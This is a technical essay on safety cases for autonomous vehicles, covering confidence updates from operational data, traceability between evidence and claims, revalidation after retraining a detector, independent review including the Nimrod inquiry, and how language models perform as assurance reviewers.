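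Operational data usually enter the assurance case through safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as collisions, and leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as a rise in low-confidence detections.

#### Estimates for each situation

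Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate estimate of the component's reliability for each. They use subjective logic, which is related to the belief functions used to combine packets before release. With r successes, s failures and a constant W, usually 2, the belief in the claim is r/(r + s + W) and the uncertainty is W/(r + s + W). With W = 2 and even starting odds, the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

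The car's situation may be uncertain, so the method divides each result among the possible situations. Suppose the braking car has 94 successes and 4 failures in low sun, and 996 successes and 2 failures in ordinary daylight. The expected success rates are 95.0% and 99.7%. The car then fails to detect a pedestrian when its light sensor readings indicate an 80% chance of low sun.

| | Low sun | Ordinary daylight |
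|---|---|---|
| Failures before | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the new failure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failures after | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Expected success rate after | 95/100.8 = 94.2% | 997/1,000.2 = 99.68% |

This rule ignores the miss as evidence of low sun. Misses are far more common in low sun, so by Bayes' theorem, a miss raises the probability of low sun from 80% to about 98.5%. Dividing the failure 80 to 20 therefore makes performance in low sun look slightly better than it is, and the error accumulates if the sensor is often unsure.

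Herd and his co-authors first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true values. They then tested a current object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 annotated images from a public collection of driving scenes. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
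| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate hides the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn among the situations where performance "appears adequate" but needs more testing, which seems to be a mistake. If the true rate were 65%, a sample of 22 independent people would include five or fewer detections less than once in 10,000 times. The 22 may not be independent, since several could come from one image, but the sensible response is to keep the car out of fog until someone shows that it can operate safely there.

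The method weights old results as heavily as new ones, so it reacts slowly if performance declines. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, and most would have almost no data. For example, a truck in fog at night appeared once, and the detector missed it. The 33% estimate for that situation comes mostly from the starting assumption.

#### A penalty for every violation

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) want confidence to grow slowly while all goes well and to drop at once when something goes wrong. Their example is a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, and they add some uncertainty because the test data may be imperfect.

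During operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With one violation in ten frames, belief in the indicator is 9/12, disbelief is 1/12 and uncertainty is 2/12. The method first merges these values with those of the claim, as if they were additional test results. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. This second step, which ordinary Bayesian updating lacks, is meant to make a violation count against the claim at once.

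In a driving simulator, belief in the claim fell when the detector missed partly hidden cones, and then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night drive produced little data, so considerable uncertainty remained. The published results are curves from single scenarios, so they show that the rule behaves as intended but not that its confidence values are accurate.

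If the detector missed 40% of the cones in every frame, the monitor would never register a violation, so confidence in a claim based on a 95.66% detection rate would keep rising. The monitor also counts a frame without cones as a success, so an hour on a road with no cones raises confidence in the cone detector. Stricter thresholds would fix the first problem, and skipping frames without cones would fix the second.

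Both methods share a problem that is harder to fix. They require a record of the detector's misses, and a car that misses a pedestrian does not normally record the miss. The CUBICS experiment used human annotations, and the cone experiment used the simulator's record of the cones' positions. On the road, a carmaker could compare the camera with a lidar, have people label a sample of recordings, or look for moments when the driver braked and the system did not. Each of these finds only some of the misses, so the resulting confidence will probably be too high.

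### Valet parking and the causes of a hazard

Confidence can also change with operating conditions before any failure occurs. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. Its safety requirement is that it must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

The analysis begins with the hazard, a possible collision with a partly hidden pedestrian, and traces the events that lead to it and follow from it. Each event depends on conditions, such as rain, fog, light and the angle of the sun for detection, or the road surface and speed for braking. These conditions become measurable attributes of the operational design domain. Heavy rain, for instance, means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

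The next step is to turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, with a node for each event and probability tables in place of the "and" and "or" gates. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. Other nodes represent the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the neural network's uncertainty. The software estimates this uncertainty by running the neural network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current weather, light and speed, and the Bayesian network calculates a new confidence value.

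This confidence value improves on the model's own uncertainty because it can fall in fog even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. But Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the calculation only in a simulator with changing weather. They do not compare the confidence values with how often the detector was right, so nobody can tell yet whether a value of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.7.

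They also use decision trees to learn the limits of safe operation from simulation runs, but the published rules need review because two of them conflict. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the permitted conditions. Another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in a drizzle would be both inside and outside its operational design domain.

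### Three events that need different responses

An alarm or an incident report can refer to three quite different events, and a team that confuses them will respond badly.

| Event | Example | Response in the car | Response in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The car does not brake for a pedestrian, who jumps clear | Bring the car to a safe state and save the recordings | Treat it as evidence against the top claim, look for the cause, and consider restricting the whole fleet |
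| Assumption violated without harm | Mud covers the windscreen on an empty road | Warn the driver, clean the screen, or switch the function off | Count how often and for how long it happens, and compare that with what the case allows |
| Packet no longer applies | Model 4.3 replaces 4.2, or PD-017 reaches its expiry date | Often none at that moment, but no new release on the old evidence | Withdraw the packet, find the claims that relied on it, and repeat the test or argue that the result carries over |

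In the second event, cars drove for 100 hours with dirty windscreens and hit nobody. This is almost no evidence that a dirty windscreen is harmless. The braking car has one critical encounter per 10,000 hours, so 100 hours would contain 0.01 of them on average.

The team also should not respond to an unsafe act as it would to an expired packet, by repeating the old test and closing the report when the model passes. If every listed assumption held when the car failed to brake, the old test is unlikely to reveal why. One failure does not by itself refute the claim, because the target allows the car to fail in 1% of critical encounters. But the team has to find out whether the failure falls within that allowance or is the first sign of a condition that nobody had listed.

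## Traceability and the effect of changes

When a packet such as PD-017 expires, somebody has to find every claim that relied on it. An engineer can do this from memory if the safety case has ten packets, but not if it has a thousand, so larger projects record the links between packets and claims as data.

A trace link is a recorded connection of a stated type between two items. Five types cover most of what the braking car needs (the identifiers are invented):

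| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derives from | One item exists because of another | Requirement R-12, "detect pedestrians by 25 metres", derives from hazard H-3, "the car approaches a pedestrian without braking" |
| Verifies | Someone offers a packet as evidence for a claim | PD-017 verifies claim C-4 about the model's miss rate |
| Assumes | An item relies on a condition | PD-017 assumes a clean windscreen |
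| Produced by | An item came from a certain tool, data set or model | PD-017 was produced by running model 4.2 on test set T9 |
| Supersedes | A new version replaces an old one | Scoring script 2.4 supersedes script 2.3 |

The links form a graph that software can search in either direction. For example, one path runs from hazard H-3 through requirement R-12, claim C-4 and packet PD-017 to model 4.2 and its training images.

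In practice, traceability is often lost between the argument and the evidence. *OntoGSN* (2025) observes that engineers handle assurance arguments as standalone graphs, separate from the evidence. If a circle in the diagram contains only the title of a test report, software cannot determine which model the report concerns. *OntoGSN* therefore turns Goal Structuring Notation into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of items and relations that software can query.

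### Three queries

To find hazards that lack evidence, a query needs to list every requirement without a current packet and every hazard without a requirement. Checking only for a path from each hazard to at least one packet can miss gaps. If H-3 has four requirements and only R-12 has a packet, that check finds a path and reports no gap. Neither query can find a hazard that nobody identified.

To find which claims rest on one simulator, the software collects the packets beneath each claim and follows their "produced by" links. It then removes one simulator, with all its packets, and lists the claims that have no evidence left. This would reveal that the two lines of argument in the earlier calculation of combined doubt shared a simulator. It would reveal that two simulators use the same friction table only if someone had linked both to the table.

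To find which packets used the old model, the software follows the "produced by" links back from model 4.2. One of these packets, PD-017, will always be a true record of that model, so it is a problem only when a claim about the current model still cites it. The query therefore also has to check which model version each claim is about.

Traceability works only if links identify exact versions. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent redesigns a battery cooling plate, replacing its 8 channels with 12. The flow simulation works on a mesh, a division of the plate's shape into small cells. If the simulation's input file still points to the old mesh, the simulation can finish normally and produce a report on the old design. A link labelled only "cooling plate" would not reveal this mistake, and a link labelled only "camera model"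 would not reveal a similar mistake with the camera model.

### Retraining the detector for night driving

The carmaker now wants the car to brake for pedestrians at night. Its developers add night images to the training data and train model 5.0 to replace model 4.2. The new model and the wider operating conditions are two changes that affect different packets.

| Packet | After the change | Argument or work needed |
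|---|---|---|
| PD-017, recorded video | Stale | Run model 5.0 on the same encounters and on new night recordings |
| Simulation of 2,000 scenes | Stale | Repeat with model 5.0; compare simulated headlights and street lamps with recordings |
| Checks on the training data | Stale | Check the new data, including for overlap with the test set |
| Track tests of the complete car | Stale | Repeat by day and by night |
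| Test of the out-of-distribution monitor | Stale | Rebuild the monitor, which compares images with the old training data |
| Hazard analysis | Survives for daylight | Add causes such as dazzle from oncoming headlights |
| Rate of critical encounters | Survives for daylight | Measure the rate at night |
| Proof about the brake controller | Survives if its assumptions hold | Show that model 5.0 sends its reports in the same format and on time |
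| Track tests of the brakes | Survives | The brakes do not depend on the model or the light; check that the tests covered cold nights |

The engineers could easily overlook the monitor because nobody has changed it, but its reference for familiar images comes from daylight data. Without an update, it would probably reject many night images, much as SMIRK's monitor rejected the construction worker. The engineers will find this dependency only if someone has linked the monitor to the training data.

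The controller proof is still mathematically correct, but it may no longer apply. Suppose model 5.0 is larger and takes 0.1 seconds longer to process an image. At 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres in that time, which reduces its margin from 6 metres to 4.6. The engineers can keep the proof, but they need to measure the delay and record it in a new packet.

#### Running the old test again

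Suppose the detector's share of the target allows it to miss up to 0.5% of pedestrians. In PD-017, model 4.2 missed 12 of 4,000 pedestrians, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate was 0.49%, just under the 0.5% allowed.

Model 5.0 misses 16 of the same 4,000. It finds 8 of the 12 that model 4.2 missed, but misses 12 that model 4.2 found. A split of 12 against 8 could easily be due to chance, so the test does not show that the new model is worse in daylight. But the upper limit on the miss rate has risen to 0.61%, so the claim about that rate no longer has enough support. The team can test more encounters or improve the model, but it cannot keep the claim just because the test found no significant difference between the models.

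Even the result of 16 misses may be too favourable. Model 4.2 had missed six children in low sun, and a developer might have added the recordings of those children to the new training data to correct this. The test set would then no longer be independent of the training data. A link from the model to "training set D7" is not detailed enough to show this overlap, so the links have to reach individual recordings.

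The night claim has no old test to repeat. About 600 independent night encounters without a miss would support the same 0.5% limit.

#### Which claims to reopen

The stale packets reopen the lowest claim about the model and the claims that depend on it: the subclaim that the camera reports pedestrians by 25 metres, the claim that the car stops in time, and the top claim. The subclaim about the brakes' deceleration stays closed. The subclaim about the controller needs the timing measurement.

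The top claim also needs new wording, since it covers only "dry urban roads in daylight", and its target may have to be divided differently. If critical encounters are twice as frequent per hour at night, the car can be allowed to fail in only 0.5% of them instead of 1%, and a detector given half of that allowance can miss at most 0.25%. A search that started from the model and looked only for its test results would miss this limit.

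A search can also flag too much. If the software follows the links up to the top claim and then down every other branch, it flags the brakes, the controller and everything else. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey which found that analyses of change tend to be too pessimistic, and that maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error. Engineers who receive hundreds of false alarms after each update will probably start dismissing them in bulk. The same paper proposes sorting the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and recording in advance how much it would cost to renew the evidence for each. The controller proof would be uncertain until someone measured the delay.

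The carmaker could avoid much of this work by keeping model 4.2 for daylight and using model 5.0 only at night. Most of the daylight evidence packets would then remain valid. However, the switch between the models would need its own hazard analysis, and the team would have to test both models at dusk, when either might be active.

### How tools build the links

Writing thousands of links by hand is slow, so several projects have tried to collect them from engineering tools. The largest is Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, evaluators currently have to reassess a component in every system that uses it because they have no trustworthy way to combine separate evaluations. GE (2022), which led a $10.5 million project in the programme, claimed that recertifying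 even modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million.

GE's project built RACK, the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit, an open-source store for evidence. RACK stores each link as a "triple", two items and the relation between them, such as "test 31 verifies requirement 12". Engineers export their requirements, test results and design records as tables, and RACK converts them into triples that use a shared vocabulary. Its standard templates reject a link to an item that does not exist. Ready-made queries list requirements with no tests or with failed tests, and show which requirements are meant to mitigate a given hazard.

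Inconsistent names make requirements hard to trace in practice. If one supplier writes "REQ-12" and another writes "REQ12", the store may treat them as two requirements and report one as untested. If somebody wrongly merges two different requirements, a single test appears to cover both. RACK's matching tool scores likely duplicates, lets a person decide whether to merge them, and keeps the original records.

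DARPA (2019) planned to evaluate the programme's tools on a single software module, then on several interacting modules and finally on a realistic military system. RACK's developers report that the target system's data filled about 170 files, and that RACK can load 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes. These figures show that the store can handle a large system, but not whether it helps certifiers make better decisions or how well its links work after a model is retrained.

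In *DesCert*, another ARCOS project, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) generate evidence while engineers are designing new software, and put that evidence into RACK. The resulting links should be more reliable than ones reconstructed afterwards, but this approach helps little with a camera model that the carmaker buys from a supplier. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces a website that keeps the programme's tools available.

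VERDICT, another tool from GE and its partners, uses a model of the system's architecture to work out how component failures and cyberattacks could combine to cause a hazard. It arranges these combinations in fault trees and attack trees, then turns the results into fragments of a safety argument. Its developers demonstrated it on a model of a delivery drone. For the braking car, such a tree could link a missed pedestrian to a failure of the camera model. Someone would still have to supply the probability of that failure, and the reliability of the link would depend on the evidence packet supporting that number.

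#### Tools for learned components

Vanderbilt University has worked more directly on systems with trained models. In *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), engineers first fill in a table that lists each component, the evidence that it works and the assumptions behind that evidence. Software then combines the table with design documents and breaks the top goal down into an argument. The paper's example is emergency braking on DeepNNCar, a small remote-controlled car. The developer still has to make the hardest judgement, which is when the evidence is sufficient.

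Vanderbilt University's *ALC Toolchain* describes a toolchain for learned components that automatically stores system models, simulation data and trained networks. The reason given is that a trained component depends on the history of its data, which people manage badly by hand across many tools. The toolchain also links safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation to design models and evidence, and comes with a demonstration on an underwater robot. It is the closest match to the retraining example because it creates the "produced by" links automatically during training.

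*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes an industrial valet parking system. People may have to write the argument patterns, but automated workflows can fill them in for a particular system. The paper gives frequent updates to data and models as one reason such systems need continuous maintenance.

#### Regenerating the argument

The plugin PRISM2GSN, which *Towards Continuous Assurance* introduced in November 2025, updates part of the argument itself. An engineer writes properties to check, such as the probability that a robot ever enters a forbidden zone. When the engineer saves the file, the plugin runs the program PRISM on a model of the robot, reads the results and writes a new argument. Each property becomes a subgoal, linked to its formula and its result.

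The paper's example is an imagined robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when the radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. The robot has no learned components, which the paper leaves to future work. Engineers manually add the links to a second verification tool and the labels that mark which goals need monitoring. Automatic analysis of changes is still a proposal.

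The plugin could also miss a change to the system, because its trigger, as the paper describes it, watches the properties file. If an engineer changed only the robot model, for instance by making the battery drain faster, the old result would stay in the argument until somebody saved the properties again. With the same kind of trigger, the braking car's safety case would update when the requirement changed but not when the detector did.

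### Why a link is not support

A "verifies" link records that somebody connected a packet to a claim, not that the packet supports it. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* preserves this distinction by describing one or more claims as "asserted to infer" another.

PRISM2GSN's own example shows the difference. One of its properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower Caution mode. The formula is

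P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)].

The formula means that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during warning-level radiation at some point. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored every later one could satisfy it, while a perfect robot would fail it if there were some chance of never meeting such radiation. So even if the plugin links the sentence, the formula and the result correctly, the result does not establish that the sentence is true.

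A test can also be linked to a requirement without checking it. For example, if a test called "R-12 check" confirms only that the camera software starts, it can pass, the store will accept its link to R-12, and the query for untested requirements will no longer return R-12. A manager who sets a short deadline for tracing 100% of requirements will probably get many such links.

Wang and colleagues' system first checks whether all the required evidence is present for the right versions, and then separately assesses the design using that evidence. In one test with the flow simulator OpenFOAM, the evidence was complete, but the verdict on the design was "fail". A traceability report that counted only links would have shown the same design as fully covered.

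Engineers can make links more informative by adding a reason. In *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities*, da Silva Oliveira, Deantoni and Ferry (2026) propose linking each change to a design model to its evidence, the interpretation of that evidence, the conditions in which it is valid and the reviewer's decision. They tried the method on a robot that follows signs, using only simulated evidence. If the link from PD-017 to the claim required a reason, its author would have to write something like "these five cities resemble the places where customers drive", which a reviewer could dispute.

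Software can check some of this reasoning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic-programming engine to analyse what a case means as well as how its parts connect. Such an engine can find contradictions, for example if one packet assumes daylight and the claim above it includes night. It cannot check whether the five cities resemble the others, because the case does not contain that information.

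The absence of a link does not prove that two items are independent either. The graph contains only the dependencies that people or tools have recorded, and they can easily overlook one, as the out-of-distribution monitor in the retraining example shows. A team can test its graph by making a small change, rerunning all the tests once, and comparing the results that changed with those marked in the graph as affected. This takes a lot of work, but it is the most direct way to find missing links.

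### No path from a requirement to the weights

A trace link can connect the requirement that the robot arm stop within 200 milliseconds to a few lines of code. A trained model has no such lines for the requirement "detect pedestrians by 25 metres". The weights that detect pedestrians also affect how the model responds to lorries, shadows and road signs. The most precise links available therefore run from the requirement to the data, and from the data to the whole model file.

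Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, illustrates this with the V-shaped diagram of system development. The usual path from detailed requirements to implementation is missing for the AI element, so engineers cannot do many of the checks that would normally give them confidence. According to Adelard, it is also often "very difficult or meaningless" to trace a failure back to a specific part of the model or to particular weights.

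Adelard says that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, and that any change to the training inputs is likely to require complete revalidation. The retraining example therefore treated every test of the camera model as stale. A change to another component or to the surroundings can also make the old test data unsuitable.

Adelard suggests that operators consider this burden before they build the system, because maintaining the justification may be feasible only where they expect very few updates. That limit may be acceptable for a nuclear plant, but it is much harder to accept for cars, since the National Academies consider continual retraining necessary in open environments. Carmakers will have to use automated tests and stored data to make full revalidation practical to repeat, or retrain less often than they would like.

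Traceability still helps engineers investigate a failure. Adelard says that version control need not differ much from that of conventional systems, provided it covers the data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. With those records, engineers can establish exactly which model failed and what went into it, even if they can't find the weights responsible.

### Whether links help people

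In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested whether trace links help with software maintenance. Their 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. With links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

This is good evidence that links help people find the code that a change affects, but it does not cover assurance review. A maintenance programmer mostly needs to find the right code, whereas a safety reviewer also has to decide whether a linked packet belongs in the argument. Links could make that decision harder if reviewers follow them and stop looking for what the author left out.

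The industrial evidence is weaker. In *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, Traub describes pilot projects at the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin with ArcCert, a tool that collects software records and builds assurance cases from them. Users report spending less time and effort preparing for certification, but Traub gives no figures and no comparison group. Even if the savings are real, they don't show that the tool helps users find more faults in a case.

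A closer experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with planted errors, some of them stale packets and others current packets that do not support their claims. Only one group would have the trace graph. That group would probably find more of the stale packets, because a query can list them. The graph might not help reviewers find the unsupportive packets, and might even hinder them, because each of these packets would have a valid link.

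## How independent reviewers use the case

Someone outside the project has to decide whether the linked packets support their claims. Usually the developer reviews the case first, and a certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning and no serious weaknesses in the evidence. Reviewers know the system less well than its developers do. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). A reviewer who has to search that much material for the argument may end up commenting mostly on the presentation.

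The Goal Structuring Notation standard describes review in four steps of increasing difficulty. The reviewer works out the argument's structure, checks its form, checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and finally looks for reasons why the premises might not be enough to support the conclusion. These steps mostly concern the argument, so the procedure below adds a check of the records it relies on.

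### A review of the braking car

The reviewer starts by comparing the top claim with what the carmaker is selling. The claim covers dry urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h. If the braking function stays on at dusk, customers will rely on it in conditions the argument does not cover. The reviewer also checks which software release the cars contain and who decided what counts as a tolerable risk.

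Reviewers next check the argument's structure. Software can find claims without support, evidence that supports no claim, and circular arguments, in which a premise depends on the conclusion. The reviewer must then ask at each step whether all the subclaims could be true while the claim above them is false. Suppose the car switches off its automatic braking function whenever the camera reports a fault. The subclaims about the camera model, the controller and the brakes may all be true of the working system, but the car will not brake automatically for anyone while the function is off.

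The reviewer then follows some of the hazards through the trace links down to the raw records. A sensible sample includes the most severe hazards and a few chosen at random, so that the developer cannot predict the selection. If 4 of a case's 40 hazards have defective evidence, five random choices have only a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and ten have a 70% chance.

For the hazard of not braking, this path leads to PD-017, the test in which the camera model missed 12 of 4,000 pedestrians. The reviewer could watch 50 randomly chosen recordings that the script scored as detections. If the model had drawn its box around a litter bin instead of the pedestrian in 2 of them, the packet might contain about 160 misses scored as detections, in addition to the 12 reported.

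The reviewer should list possible defeaters before reading the developer's list. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of defeaters, including those both missed. If the developer found 20 and the reviewer found 10, of which 8 were on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 8, or 25. With only 4 on both lists, it would be 50. This assumes that the two searches are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. In practice both sides tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

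Finally, the reviewer records each unresolved issue, as in the earlier entry about missing glare, and names a person responsible for it. The record should also list what the reviewer did not examine. If the reviewer followed only 10 of 40 hazards, for example, an acceptance letter that omits this will give readers too much confidence.

### What a reviewer can reproduce

A good packet lets a reviewer repeat much of the analysis, but not all of it. For PD-017, the division might look like this:

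| Part of the packet | What the reviewer can do | What the reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and its upper limit | Recalculate both from the stored scores | The encounters are independent |
| Scores | Run the scoring script again and judge a sample by eye | The lidar distances, unless there is a calibration record |
| Model outputs | Run model 4.2 on the archived video | Customers' cars contain the same model, unless the reviewer reads it from a car and compares hashes |
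| Exclusions | Compare the packet with the recording car's log | Nobody left whole drives out of the log |
| Threshold set in advance | Check the date of the signed approval | Nobody had seen early results |
| Separate test data | Search the training data for the same recordings | No other recording of the same scene is in the training data under a different name |
| Representative cities | Compare weather, streets and pedestrians with public data | The remaining differences do not matter |

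The reviewer can rely less on trust by bringing new data. If the true miss rate is 0.30%, a test on 200 encounters that the reviewer chooses should produce about 0.6 misses on average. A test this small cannot confirm the rate, but five or more misses would be strong evidence against it, because a 0.30% rate would produce that many in only about one in 2,500 such tests. This holds only if the reviewer did not pick especially difficult encounters.

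### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot air duct.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The flight record was weak support for that assumption because engineers had modified the aircraft since it entered service, including for refuelling in the air, so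 part of the record came from a different configuration.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included the fire hazard from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable.

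The independent review failed because QinetiQ did not read BAE Systems' reports. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the decisive meeting and later supported the sign-off. Even a short review would probably have exposed the problem. If 40% of the hazards are open, a random sample of five has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one open hazard.

### Confirmation bias

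The Nimrod's safety case is a standard example in a wider criticism of safety cases that Nancy Leveson of MIT set out in 2011. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. Leveson proposed that they try to show the system is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who follow a prescriptive standard have the same bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. They are right, but a written argument helps only if a critic reads it. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who operate the system.

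Another reply is to put the counterarguments into the case. An extension of Goal Structuring Notation lets an author draw a challenge to any part of the argument and mark that part as defeated. But the author still chooses which challenges to draw. A carmaker could have a second team write the best possible case against releasing the braking car, and judge the team by the challenges it finds. This comes closest to Leveson's proposal, but it costs more, and a manager under pressure to release the car can still overrule the second team.

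Leveson seems right about the people who write assurance cases. The replies to her are persuasive only where a reviewer has the time to read the evidence and the authority to reject the case.

### Comparing a case with reviewed ones

Researchers have put much more effort into building safety cases for autonomous vehicles than into evaluating them, according to Wagner's SAE paper *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). In Wagner's three-stage method, reviewers assess the argument by tracing it to safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. They then assess the quality of the evidence in a structured way.

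Wagner applied the method to cases from several developers, which allowed repeated refinement during development. According to Wagner, clear links to industry standards make assessments more efficient and reveal potential gaps while the developer can still change the design.

A reference case helps reviewers notice what is missing from a new case, which is harder than criticising what is on the page. If the reference has a branch on emergency vehicles and the new case has none, the gap is obvious. But an omission in the reference can spread to every case compared with it, and developers may copy its structure without having the evidence to support it. Repeated assessment during development can also make a reviewer less independent. A reviewer who has suggested many of the corrections is partly an author of the case, so somebody else should probably review the final version.

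### Language models as reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and their co-authors tested whether language models can review assurance cases. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases from medicine, computing and the car industry. Each model reviewed each case against the four criteria of the notation's standard, using three styles of prompt and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews.

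The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their averages all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. The agreement statistics do not support Yu and colleagues' interpretation of these averages as a shared view that the cases were of moderate quality. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in 9 of 12 comparisons. Kappa may have been low because the four cases were of similar quality, which would leave few differences for the models to agree on. Either way, a score of 3 from one of these models is very weak evidence of a particular case's quality.

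The written comments were more useful than the scores. For example, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a safety case for a drug pump claimed that overdoses were prevented but gave no evidence. One of the paper's authors rated all the comments, again with 1 as the best score. The average ratings for informativeness were between 1.1 and 2.05 when the prompt asked for each problem, its description and a remedy in turn, compared with 2.65 to 3.65 for a plain prompt. However, every model sometimes made things up, such as elements that the case did not contain. The models also failed to list all the duplicated labels when told to look for them.

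A short program can find every unsupported claim and duplicated label. It would be more interesting to know whether a model can find bad inferences, but the study cannot show this because nobody had a reference list of the faults in each case. The models also received only the text of the arguments, without the underlying evidence, and no argument had more than 76 elements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would probably do better, but measuring the improvement would still require cases with known faults.

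Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers must refine what the models produce. They also cite NASA's Graydon and Lehman (2025), who examined proposals to use language models for assurance work and found that more research is needed to determine whether the models are capable of it. That position is sensible, and it still allows reviewers to use a model to suggest doubts that a person then checks.

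### How AI help can narrow a search

Even a capable AI assistant could make a review worse by directing people's attention. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes this argument about hazard analysis. When an engineer checks an AI-drafted list of hazards, four things can go wrong. The draft influences what the engineer considers a hazard. The engineer spends most of the time checking the listed items. The engineer also doubts any finding that the AI did not make. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

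In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects multiply the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which reduces it from 85% to about 8.6%. Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68,

or 68%, less than the engineer would have found without help. Siddique compares this with other ways of working:

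| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts, one engineer checks | 68% |
| The engineer does the analysis, the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One engineer works first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations, not measurements, and calls for experiments to replace them. Some of the assumptions look too harsh. For instance, Siddique assumes that cutting the available time by 40% cuts the engineer's ability by 40%, although people probably find the most obvious hazards in the first few hours. The 88% is also weaker evidence for the AI than it seems, because the same formula gives the three engineers almost 88% without the AI.

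The paper's safe threshold for the second way of working is wrong. Siddique states that the AI must find at least 74% of the hazards for the result to be no worse than the engineer's own 85%. But the paper's formula gives about 84%, so the AI would have to be nearly as good as the engineer. With 74%, the two together would find only 76%.

There is some evidence for the underlying effect. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the system's abilities. Whether safety engineers react the same way is unknown, but as a precaution, it takes little effort for a reviewer to write down hazards and doubts before reading a model's suggestions. When the developer has used AI, the reviewer should ask who or what wrote the first draft of each hazard analysis, because the finished tables can look identical whether an engineer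 thought them through or merely approved them.

### What outside authorities require

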